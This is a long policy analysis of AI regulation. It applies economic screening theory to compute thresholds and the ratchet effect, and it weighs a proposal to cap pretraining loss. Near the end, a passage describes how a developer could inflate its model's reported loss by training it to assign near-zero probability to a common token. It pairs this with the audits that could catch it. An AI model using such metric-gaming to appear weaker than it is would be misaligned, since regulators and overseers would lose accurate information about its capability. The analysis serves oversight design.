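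If a version with a units of one quality and b of the other sells at price P, and neither edge buyer would gain from it, then 3a + 2b ≤ P and 2a + 3b ≤ P. Averaging these gives 2.5a + 2.5b ≤ P, so the middle buyer wouldn't gain from it either. The seller therefore cannot offer the middle buyer a better deal without also attracting at least one edge buyer, and its best compromise is to sell the same version to a whole band of buyers.

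*Identification and Estimation of Multidimensional Screening* (Aryal and Zincenko, 2026) summarises the solution by dividing buyers into three groups. The seller excludes buyers with low tastes, bunches those in the middle so that different types get the same version, and gives each type at the top its own version.

Rochet and Choné's seller could separate its buyers, but it bunches them because that makes more money. The seller studied by Laffont and colleagues can't separate its buyers whatever prices it sets. This difference matters to a regulator that wants information, not revenue, because Rochet and Choné's theorem does not prove that two well-chosen instruments would fail to reveal two private facts.

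### When one number is enough

In some problems, several private facts affect people's choices only through one combination of them. Rochet and Stole describe a model by Biais, Martimort and Rochet (2000) in which a dealer sells a risky asset to investors. The investors privately know their own estimate of the asset's value and how much of it they already hold. Their demand depends only on that estimate minus an allowance for the risk they already carry, so the dealer can use the ordinary theory of screening on one private fact.

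A regulator may also do nearly as well by treating each private fact separately. Armstrong and Sappington extend Baron and Myerson's example to a firm with two products, each with its own unknown cost. If a firm with a low cost for one product is at least twice as likely as other firms to have a low cost for the other, the best policy is to apply Baron and Myerson's formula to each product on its own. If the costs are independent, it is better to let the price of one product depend on the cost of the other. With the numbers used above, the price of a high-cost product should be 5 if the firm's other product has a low cost and 7 if both costs are high, instead of 6 in either case. This raises consumers' average gain from the two products only from 40 to 40.5.

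A second private fact can even help the regulator if it knows how that fact relates to the first. Suppose a firm with a unit cost of 2 always has fixed costs 14 higher than a firm with a unit cost of 4, perhaps because it bought better machinery. If the low-cost firm claims a unit cost of 4, it gains 12 on its sales but loses 14 in compensation for its fixed costs. If the high-cost firm claims a unit cost of 2, it gains 14 in compensation but loses 16 on its sales. Neither firm gains by lying, so the regulator does not have to pay extra for honest reports.

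Yang (2022), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, identifies conditions under which someone designing contracts should not also make people clear a wasteful hurdle, such as a queue, to get one. In an example Yang takes from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, an insurer puts its office on the fifth floor of a building without a lift so that only people with strong hearts apply. The stairs can help the insurer because the people who want insurance most find them hardest to climb. A queue wouldn't help if high-risk people were more often out of work and so had more time to wait.

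Yang proves that if people who value the main product more also tend to find the hurdle easier, the designer does best to screen with the main product alone, however many private facts determine how hard the hurdle is for each person. Such a hurdle can only stop less keen buyers from posing as keen ones, whereas a seller mostly has to stop keen buyers from pretending to be less keen in order to pay less. As a partial converse, Yang proves that if keener buyers tend to find the hurdle harder, then for some preferences the best contract has to include it.

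### What carries over to AI rules

Most of these economic models let the regulator or seller set payments freely, but AI laws do not pay developers to reveal that they have unusually efficient methods. Officials could offer lighter duties as a reward, but the lightest duties would then go to the developers who get the most capability from a given amount of compute.

Some of the theory holds without payments. The revelation principle applies to any set of outcomes, with or without money. One choice still cannot separate a continuous range of types with two private facts, because no schedule of payments can separate them, and having no payments is the same as setting every payment to zero.

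Results about the best rule do not carry over in the same way. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, returned to Baron and Myerson's problem and found conditions under which the best rule is a simple price cap. In the example with costs of 2 and 4, the regulator's best cap is 4. Both types of firm charge 4, so the regulator never learns the cost, and consumers gain 18 on average instead of 20. If the low cost had a probability above 9/16, a cap of 2 would be better for consumers, even though the high-cost firm would close. Similarly, if developers can exceed a compute limit only by accepting duties, those that prefer to stay under it gather at the limit.

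Audits can replace some of the payments. Suppose an audit gives the wrong answer one time in five. The regulator lets a firm that reports a cost of 4 charge that price, pays it 4 if the audit agrees and fines it 16 if it doesn't. An honest firm breaks even on average. A low-cost firm that lies loses an average of 12 from the audit, which cancels its profit from lying. Armstrong and Sappington show that even a fairly inaccurate audit can give the regulator the same result as knowing the cost, provided that fines can be as large as necessary and the firm doesn't mind risk.

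AI laws meet neither condition very well. They cap fines, and this scheme would fine one honest firm in five, which would be hard to defend in court. When fines are too small, the low-cost firm keeps some of its information rent. Checking only the reports that firms have a reason to fake is easier to apply. In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984), the regulator audits firms that report high costs. Developers facing compute rules have a reason to understate their capabilities, so the equivalent is to check claims of low capability. Europe's procedure for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk already puts the burden of proof on developers that make such claims.

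AI duties come in steps, while the sellers studied by Armstrong and by Rochet and Choné can adjust their terms by tiny amounts. The argument for excluding the weakest buyers depends on tiny adjustments, because a small price increase must lose an even smaller share of buyers. It also depends on the seller keeping the extra money, and a government that imposes paperwork keeps nothing. The exclusion theorem is therefore only an analogy for AI rules, as is Rochet and Choné's explanation of why sellers profit from bunching. Developers instead bunch at a threshold because their duties jump there, and this can occur with only one private fact.

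The most serious difference is that officials care about the developer's private information for its own sake. In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator and a low-cost firm both want the firm to sell more. An AI regulator may want the most efficient developers to use less compute than others, because each unit gives them more capability, but those developers have the most to gain from using more.

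In the compute model from the previous section, this conflict can prevent any set of charges from working. Suppose two developers both have a commercial value of 2, with efficiencies of 1 and 4, and officials want neither to exceed an effective compute of 1. The less efficient developer should then use 1 unit of compute and the more efficient one 0.25. Officials attach a higher charge, in fees or in duties, to the larger run. Before any charges, the less efficient developer would make 1 from the larger run and 0.75 from the smaller, so it will choose the larger run only if the extra charge is at most 0.25. The more efficient developer would make 3 from the larger run and 1.75 from the smaller, so it will choose the smaller run only if the extra charge is at least 1.25. No extra charge can meet both conditions, so at least one developer will not choose the run officials intend for it.

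Under the single-crossing condition, the more efficient developer always gains more from extra compute, but here it is also the one officials want to hold back. Lewis and Sappington found a similar conflict in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988). If a firm's marginal costs fall as its output grows, the right price is lower when demand is higher, but a firm with high demand gains most from a high price. They concluded that the regulator should in that case set a single price and ignore what the firm knows. The equivalent for compute is one limit for all developers. The conflict disappears if officials believe that the benefits of more capable models outweigh the harm, because they would then also want efficient developers to train more.

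The same conflict limits the use of Yang's theorem. Large companies with legal departments probably gain more from big training runs and find paperwork easier, and Yang advises against using a hurdle to sort people in that situation. But Yang assumes that the designer can charge money and that the socially best allocation does not give less to the types that want more. A regulator that wants to restrain the most efficient developers violates the second assumption. Paperwork may also make models safer, which would give it value beyond sorting developers.

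Finally, all these results depend on the regulator keeping its promises. In the example with costs of 2 and 4, a firm that reports a cost of 4 has to charge 6. A year later, everyone knows that its cost is 4, and both sides could gain by agreeing to a lower price. If the regulator will agree to this, a low-cost firm can expect 8 from lying in the first year and 12 in the second, for a total of 20 instead of 16, so the regulator has to pay more to get honest reports. Audits have a similar weakness, because if the threat of an audit makes every firm honest, the regulator has no reason to pay for one.

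Armstrong and Sappington note that the revelation principle can fail when a regulator deals with a firm repeatedly and cannot commit to future rules. The regulator may then do better with a rule under which firms do not always reveal their types. Compute rules are close to this case because European law requires the Commission to adjust its threshold as algorithms improve. The Commission therefore cannot promise to ignore what developers reveal about their efficiency, which gives them a reason to hide it. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

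## The case for compute as a first filter

Regulators can use training compute to decide which developers to question, even though it doesn't show what a model can do. Most supporters of compute thresholds defend them on this ground. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" but conclude that no other measure works better for identifying the models that deserve a closer look.

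### What crossing the threshold should trigger

Compute is a loose guide to capability, and Heim and Koessler add that capability is only a loose guide to risk. They conclude that a crude measure like compute should trigger only duties that are cheap and easy to reverse, and a more precise measure should decide the expensive ones. A company that crossed the compute threshold would notify the regulator and test its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Some precautions, such as protecting the model against theft, could start at the threshold, provided the developer could drop them if the model turned out to be harmless.

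Other regulators already work in two steps. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before starting a full ecological risk assessment.

We should judge a filter by how many dangerous models it misses and how many harmless ones it catches, not by whether it ranks models correctly. Developer X's model was trained with more compute than developer Y's and was weaker, but that would not matter if officials tested both. The harm comes when Y's model falls below the threshold and nobody has to examine it.

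The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made a similar case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim co-wrote. He also co-wrote the main studies on verifying compute and on how capabilities spread, so the agreement among these papers is less independent than it looks.

Some defenders of compute thresholds care most about small companies. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that measuring dangerous capabilities directly would mean testing every new model. Such tests are slow and expensive, and many startups, unlike large companies, could not manage them. A threshold that rose slowly over time would limit the testing to a handful of developers. Heim and Koessler estimate the computing cost of a training run at about $70 million for 10^26 operations and $7 million for 10^25.

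This protection weakens over time if the threshold stays fixed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that pace, the $70 million run would cost about $7 million after seven years. The revenue tests in the American state laws protect small companies more directly. Transformer's argument is mainly for having some easy way to decide which models to test. It prefers compute because alternatives such as the number of users only become clear after release.

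### Counting compute and checking the count

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, traces when a developer learns how much compute a model will use. The developer usually settles the design one to three months before training. Two to six weeks before training, it runs small trials to predict how the full-size model will behave. It commits the chips between a few days and two weeks before the start, and the training run takes two to six months. Erben and colleagues recommend that the developer notify the regulator when it commits the chips.

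The count is also fairly easy to reproduce. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Estimates based on chips, however, can differ from those based on parameters by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues therefore treat only an implausible mismatch, such as a tenfold one, as evidence of a false report. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and reported half of that might well pass this comparison.

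Outsiders can estimate training compute better if they have access to records. When a developer rents chips, its cloud provider knows how many it used, for how long, and how they were connected. From this, the provider can calculate an upper limit on the size of a training run without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is therefore easier to check than efficiency, which an outsider cannot check without studying the training recipe. But about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where European officials cannot easily reach them, and a developer could split its work among several providers. Where the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, the provider's figures add little.

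In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, with its user, hours and data, and let an outside auditor check the logs. They argue that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. The logs are meant to show how a company divides its computing between research and customers, but an auditor could also use them to add up the jobs behind a single model.

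Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The developer might have hidden half the compute or trained the model unusually efficiently. The test score doesn't show which, but either answer would interest a regulator.

A developer just above a compute threshold can get under it with little harm to its model. With the same methods and data, cutting compute does produce a weaker model, whereas a developer can easily train a model to do badly on a particular test. Heim and Koessler are right that nobody can shrink a run drastically and keep its capability, but a developer just above the threshold needs only a small cut. Under the scaling law in the earlier example, trimming a run from 1.44 × 10^26 to 10^26 raises loss by less than 2%. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also criticizes thresholds for giving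 developers a reason to use less compute.

### Who reaches a new capability first

Better methods reduce the compute that a given capability requires, which seems to undermine a fixed threshold. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) accept this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* but argue that large spenders still matter most. They distinguish two effects of cheaper training, whether the savings come from better algorithms or better chips. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given capability. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money.

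Suppose three developers have 100, 10 and 1 units of compute, and some dangerous capability requires an effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) of 200. When everyone's efficiency is 1, nobody has the capability. The largest developer gets it when efficiency reaches 2, the second when efficiency reaches 20, and the third when efficiency reaches 200. By the time the second developer has it, the largest has an effective compute of 2,000. A regulator watching the largest developer sees each new capability when it first appears and has some time to prepare before it spreads.

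Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that efficiency improvements reach every developer equally. Without that assumption, a smaller developer overtakes a larger one whenever its efficiency advantage exceeds its compute disadvantage, as developer Y's did. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that companies keep some discoveries to themselves, but expect this to widen the leaders' advantage, since the largest companies employ many of the best researchers.

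Hyperdimensional argues that developers short of compute, including startups, universities and Chinese companies facing export controls, have the most reason to use it efficiently, and notes that many of the resulting methods are free for anyone to read. This supports watching the largest spenders, because they can use published methods too. Efficiency gains seriously weaken the case for watching them only if the gains stay private and are big enough to outweigh the gap in compute.

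This argument also doesn't fully match the laws it supports. Pilz and colleagues write about companies with large budgets, but a compute threshold applies to single training runs. A company with one of the largest budgets in the world can spend it on many runs of moderate size. Anthropic's statement that some of its 2026 models advanced the state of the art with less than 10^26 FLOP fits this pattern. The company was still a large spender, but a 10^26 threshold would not have covered those models.

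### How many models the thresholds will catch

A filter also fails if it catches more models than officials can examine. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above various training-compute thresholds up to 2028. They expected the total computing power available for AI to grow about 4.1-fold a year, blending a detailed forecast of 3.4 with a historical rate of 6.3. They assumed that 40% of it would train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions found for 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, including the largest run's share of the total, which ranged from 5% to 50%.

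| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year end | 45 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year end | 7 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year end | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 15 | 7–35 |

The first three rows give median totals that include older models. At the 2028 median, the EU's 36-person evaluation unit would have between four and five models per person. The last row uses what Kumar and Manning call a frontier-connected threshold, which moves with the largest training run so far. The count stays between 14 and 16 new models in each year of the forecast because the threshold rises as training runs grow.

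Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% range. This is a weak test because they had used the same data to build the forecast. Their source, Epoch AI's database of notable models, leaves out obscure ones, so their median forecasts are probably too low. On the other hand, they may count models that the EU's rules would not cover, such as those released only in China. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models as they did before 2024, and it does not account for companies that stop just short of a threshold.

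Erben and colleagues reached a similar view of what is manageable, recommending that the European threshold be raised to 10^26 FLOP and used to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They answered critics who point out that small models can outperform large ones by noting that the AI Act would still let the Commission designate a dangerous model below the threshold. This safeguard relies on officials noticing the small model by some other means.

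### Moving the threshold as methods improve

Because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time, defenders of compute thresholds usually propose updating them regularly. If the typical developer's efficiency triples, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP has to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to cover models with the same effective compute as before.

Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold. Officials may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or society may get better at coping with them. Lowering the threshold also brings in smaller companies, while better methods are already bringing more of them up to it. This is a problem for proposals to cut the American figure to 10^25, and Erben and colleagues would lower a threshold only as a last resort.

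Lowering the threshold to match average progress in training efficiency corrects for gains that developers share, but not for differences between them. Even if officials measured average progress perfectly, the new threshold would be right for a developer with average methods, but a developer three times as efficient could still train a model with almost three times the intended effective compute and stay below the threshold, just as it could before the update.

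Officials could correct for those differences only by giving each developer its own threshold, with a lower one for more efficient developers. This would amount to regulating effective compute. Heim and Koessler advise against it because there is no agreed way to measure effective compute, and because publishing the figure could reveal a company's progress to its competitors. Developers' incentives are another obstacle.

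### The ratchet effect

Managers in centrally planned economies held back output because they knew that if a factory beat its target this year, the planners would raise the target next year. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses a planner who cannot see how productive a firm is and cannot promise to ignore what it learns. An earlier version (1983) shows that a productive firm compares what it loses now by posing as an unproductive one with what it gains later from an easier target. The firm hides its productivity if the later gain is big enough, reveals it if the gain is small, and in between does each with some probability.

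The same comparison works for compute. In the earlier formula, profit is v√(AC) − C. Suppose everyone knows v is 2, and officials want no model to exceed an effective compute of 1. In the first year they set no limits and watch how much compute each developer uses. In the second year they give each developer a limit based on the efficiency they inferred.

A developer with an efficiency of 1 uses 1 unit of compute. A developer with an efficiency of 4 would like to use 4 units, for a profit of 4. That would reveal its efficiency, and officials would limit it to 0.25 units in the second year, cutting its profit to 1.75. If it instead uses 1 unit, like the less efficient developer, it makes a profit of 3 in the first year. Officials then limit it to 1 unit, and it makes 3 again.

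Hiding lowers this developer's profit by 1 in the first year and raises it by 1.25 in the second, so the developer will hide if it values a given profit next year at more than 80% of the same profit today. Its second model then has an effective compute of 4, four times what officials wanted.

The regulator could weaken this incentive by updating less often. Suppose officials set no limits for two years and individual limits for the third, and the developer counts each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's. Hiding then costs 1.9 and gains about 1.0, so the developer has no reason to do it. But this leaves developers without any limit for two years, and officials may be unable to keep their promise to wait. Freixas and colleagues note that a new planner may not feel bound by the old one's scheme, and that planners acquire new information they will want to use.

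Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a similar relationship in which the person being regulated can have any ability within a range and is free to quit after the first period. They found that no first-period contract gets everyone to reveal their ability, because a generous payment for admitting to high ability also attracts people of lower ability, who take the money and leave.

AI developers give up less by hiding their efficiency than the firm in these models does. The firm had to produce less, whereas a developer can train the model it wants, keep its methods unpublished and describe them to officials in general terms. Even light duties might therefore be enough to make hiding efficiency worthwhile. But the duties in force are mostly testing, security and paperwork, so escaping them is worth far less than escaping a strict limit on compute.

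Freixas and colleagues described a closer parallel in car emissions, where a manufacturer that shows it can build a cleaner engine may invite a stricter standard. Erben and colleagues' plan to investigate models that perform unusually well for their compute could have a similar effect, since an honest developer would attract an investigation by using compute efficiently.

### Thresholds tied to the largest run or to public methods

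The ratchet works only if a developer's own efficiency affects the rule it faces. Basing a common threshold on average efficiency weakens that link. Suppose ten developers face a threshold of 1 unit divided by their average efficiency. Nine have an efficiency of 1, and the tenth has an efficiency of 4 but has told officials it is 1. If the tenth told the truth, the average would rise to 1.3 and the threshold would fall to 0.77 units, compared with 0.25 if the rule depended on its efficiency alone. It would have less reason to lie, but the truth would also tighten the threshold less, and it could still train a model with an effective compute of almost 3.1 units without crossing it.

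A frontier-connected threshold removes the link completely, because it depends only on how much compute the largest run used, not on any developer's efficiency. If the threshold is one-tenth of the largest run, a developer below it can match the effective compute of the largest model only by being more than ten times as efficient as that model's developer. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at about a third of the largest run would catch a median of 6 to 8 new models a year, and one at about 1/32 would catch 20 to 24. Lowering the threshold from the first level to the second would roughly triple the number of models to examine and multiply by ten the efficiency advantage a developer needs to match the largest model from below the threshold.

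Erben and colleagues warn that leading companies could move this kind of threshold by disclosing information strategically. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which sets the threshold at 5 × 10^25. If the company behind that run overstated it as 8 × 10^26, the threshold would rise to 8 × 10^25 and exempt the company's own smaller model at 7 × 10^25. A company that kept its largest run secret would hold the threshold down and leave more of its rivals' models above it. Audits would help in both cases because outsiders can check compute. This kind of threshold would also make it harder for developers to plan, because a competitor's run could change their duties.

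The more basic limitation is that models just below the threshold become more capable over time. If the largest run, and the threshold with it, grows fourfold in a year while efficiency triples, a model just below the threshold has twelve times the effective compute of one a year earlier. This suits a regulator who wants to see new capabilities when they first appear, but not one worried about a fixed danger, such as help with making a weapon, because developers who reach that capability later will do so below the threshold. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to build defences.

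Officials who want to hold capability steady could instead tie the threshold to public methods. They would take the best published training recipe, work out how much compute it needs to reach a chosen score, and lower the threshold as better recipes appeared. Secret methods would not enter the calculation, so a developer could admit to them without lowering its own threshold. Publishing them would lower it, which gives a developer near the threshold another reason to keep its research secret. And if unpublished methods make a developer three times as efficient as the best public recipe, it can train a model with three times the effective compute that officials had in mind without having to notify anyone.

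## The case for reporting pretraining loss as well

Reporting pretraining loss would reveal much of the advantage a developer gets from secret training methods. In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss figures, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use the measure to agree on limits on development.

### How to calculate the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". If the probability was 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. If it was 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The tester repeats this for every token in a long text and takes the average:

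L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

Here T is the number of tokens, and Σ is the sum over all of them. Researchers also call L the cross-entropy loss, or the log-perplexity because perplexity is e raised to the power L.

The same probabilities can compress text. Greene explains in *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) that a token the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts better produces a smaller file.

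Both better methods and extra compute lower the loss, so a regulator that ranked the models of developers X and Y by loss would get the order right. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, Y's loss is about 2% lower than X's, although Y used half as much compute.

The newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a similar argument from a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models. The staff member doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

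### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. In his view, surprising new capabilities emerge mainly when compression improves, so he thinks perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves.

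*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki wants the leading developers to agree on how to test their most advanced models, and on how to challenge the arguments that those models are safe, before anyone uses them. He also wants common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Companies would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

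He does not say where the first limit should be, but he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects current auditing methods to work less well as models improve.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Loss figures from different companies are hard to compare. Loss is only distantly related to the tests that people can act on, since nobody can tell from a figure of 0.70 whether a model could help make a weapon. It doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the minimum loss, and a small fall near it may be a bigger advance than the same fall at a higher loss.

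### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI measured 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the models were used to compress the code, GPT-4 would need about 164 kilobytes to store a million tokens, and the model at 0.76 about 137.

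Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines to the points, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate. At the later rate, it would take less than one, and OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

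The exact ratio depends on how METR draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. The sample also consists of code, and developers have trained recent models on more code, which would improve their ability to predict code more than their other abilities.

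Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tests how much the choice of text matters, using models whose trained parameters anyone can download. It reports their losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses agreed closely. This weakens the objection about code, although OpenAI may have changed its data in ways that the makers of these models did not.

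### What METR can say about the cause

Loss may have fallen faster because OpenAI used much more compute, found better methods or chose training data closer to its test code. OpenAI plotted loss against date, so readers cannot separate these causes using its chart. Raschka asked for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Cotra and Denain discuss several interpretations of the acceleration and what further data would help.

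Some commentators thought METR had overlooked a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of stored research at once and draw on computing power it had been unable to use. On this account, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up, and the rate should slow when the backlog runs out. If AI systems had instead begun to speed up the research, the steep fall could continue.

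Compute figures for the 13 models would help settle part of this, because a bigger training run would show up as more compute and stored research would show up as more efficiency. But even with both numbers, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

METR also cannot infer that capability sped up by the same amount. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, showed no break in trend in early 2026, and neither did METR's own index. METR had some reason to expect a break because it thinks loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence.

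Techkoll reports that three METR researchers offered a possible explanation on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from using extra output tokens to write out longer reasoning. Improving this can raise benchmark scores while hardly changing the loss. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mostly from better use of output tokens and its 2026 progress came more from pretraining, benchmark scores could rise steadily throughout. The researchers published this hypothesis in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports.

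Anthropic answered Pachocki by publishing its own loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

### Models with similar loss and different scores

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it alone as a limit because it does not measure gains from RL, developers can change it by how they train and test, and a limit on it would push them towards RL, which could be more dangerous.

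oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives his examples, in which capability is a score on an index labelled AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 140 |
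| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost equal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. The best models on Epoch AI's index have been improving by 16.6 points a year, so if the two scales are comparable, 22 points is about 16 months of progress. GPT-4.5 is even harder to explain by loss, because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

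Kaplan picked these examples to make his point, and they include the models that introduced large-scale RL, when its effect was probably largest. But wider evidence supports him. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures of capability sped up when developers began using more RL, spending more compute on answering questions and training models to reason at length. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in those years.

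Ivanov predicted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which was 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved.

Ivanov's two variables, loss and a date, accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. But his models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and almost any measure of size would predict much of the variation across such a range. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how well loss and a date would distinguish the much more similar models that a regulator needs to tell apart. Ivanov also doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies, which may spend far more on later training.

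### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

Developers split text into tokens in different ways. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Because loss is an average per token, it depends on how the text is split.

Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. One company's software divides the text into 1,300 tokens, for a loss of 0.90 per token. The other's divides it into 1,800 shorter tokens, for a loss of 0.65 per token. A lower limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second company but not the first.

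Davidmanheim points out that the real situation is similar, since Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Any simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit. OpenAI researchers replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. The arithmetic is easy, since dividing the total by the number of characters gives both companies in the example the same figure. Ivanov made a similar correction for his 19 models.

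The test text also has to be the same. Kaplan says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures come from different data, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The text would have to be new, because a model that had trained on it would predict it too well.

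Someone would then have to run each pretrained model on that text. A cloud provider's records can help an auditor check compute, but they would not be enough for this. Companies would need to give the auditor access to the model or run the test themselves under supervision.

### How a developer could raise its loss

If a high loss means lighter duties, a developer has an incentive to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example. A model could be extremely capable and still have an infinite loss on any text containing the letter Z, if it never produces that letter. It would give Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

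A less obvious version needs only a small change to the model. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a million to a token that makes up 1% of the test text. Each appearance of that token then has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average by about 0.13. The reported loss becomes 0.89, close to GPT-4's, though the model can still do nearly everything it could before.

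An auditor would probably catch this trick, because most of the extra loss comes from one token. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the pretraining code and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden. Other changes are harder to judge. A company might, for good reasons, start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps instead of continuing a text. The models' loss on the standard test would rise, and an auditor would have to decide whether to count that as cheating.

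Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought a company could easily raise perplexity with almost no harm to the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but considered a pretrained model's loss harder to game than most other measures. There is little evidence for either view, because OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures voluntarily, when no duties depended on them. Frankel and Kartik's theory implies that such figures are more informative than the ones companies would report under a binding rule.

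### What a limit on loss would do

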